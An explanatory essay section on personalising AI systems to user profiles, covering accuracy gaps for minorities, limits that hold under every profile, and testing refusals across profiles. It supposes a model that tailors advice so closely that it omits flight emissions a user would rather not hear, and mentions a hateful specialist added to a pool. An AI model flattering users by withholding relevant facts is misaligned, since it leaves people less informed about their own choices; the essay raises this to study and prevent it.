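A system that guesses accurately overall can still be unfair to a minority. Suppose it guesses correctly for 90% of the majority and 40% of the minority, which works out to 75% of all users. Guessing then beats the compromise on average, but people in the minority get an average value of 0.4 instead of 0.6. They would be better off if the system had no profiles and gave everyone z. Developers should measure accuracy separately for each group, and show users the profile the system is using so that they can correct it.

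### Advice that suits the user too well

A correct profile can also do harm. Suppose the woman who flies to see her mother resents being lectured about her trips, and her profile records this. A model that follows the profile closely might leave out how much more carbon the flight emits than the train. She might like that answer better, but she would know less about her choice.

Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation can create echo chambers and reinforce people's biases, which is partly why they prefer a small set of shared reward functions. Tailored advice is also likely to be more persuasive. Poole and Jahanbakhsh don't think changing the method can remove this risk, so they recommend telling users when a system has tailored its answer.

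Developers could limit what a profile can change. It might affect the order of the arguments, the tone and the final recommendation, but not the facts or whether the answer mentions a serious objection. The frequent flyer could still get advice that puts her mother first, with one plain sentence about emissions.

### Limits for every profile

Some requests affect people who have no profile in the system. If a user who values control asks how to read her partner's messages in secret, her profile counts in favour of helping, but no profile represents her partner's wishes. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could train a specialist on hateful posts and add it to the pool as one more community.

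These are reasons for limits that apply whichever profile is active. The system has to check those limits separately, before it combines or compares profiles. If safety were just one of ten equally weighted profiles, an answer that scored 0 on safety and 1 on the other nine would still average 0.9.

Deciding what the limits should be is harder, because people disagree about them too. A long list of limits would bring back a single set of values for everyone. Preventing serious harm to others is easier to justify as a common rule than a particular view of religion, family or ambition.

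Removing unusual profiles is a poor substitute for such rules. Halpern and colleagues measure how often each reward function disagrees with the population, and prove that a developer can drop the extreme ones without losing much accuracy in matching the overall vote. But suppose a population splits 90/10 on every question. The minority's reward disagrees with 90% of people and the majority's with 10%. A cut-off at five times the lowest possible disagreement, or 50%, would remove the minority's profile even if its views were harmless. It would also keep a dangerous opinion that most people share.

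A developer can test a limit by sending the same dangerous requests under every profile, including invented extreme ones, and checking whether the model still refuses.
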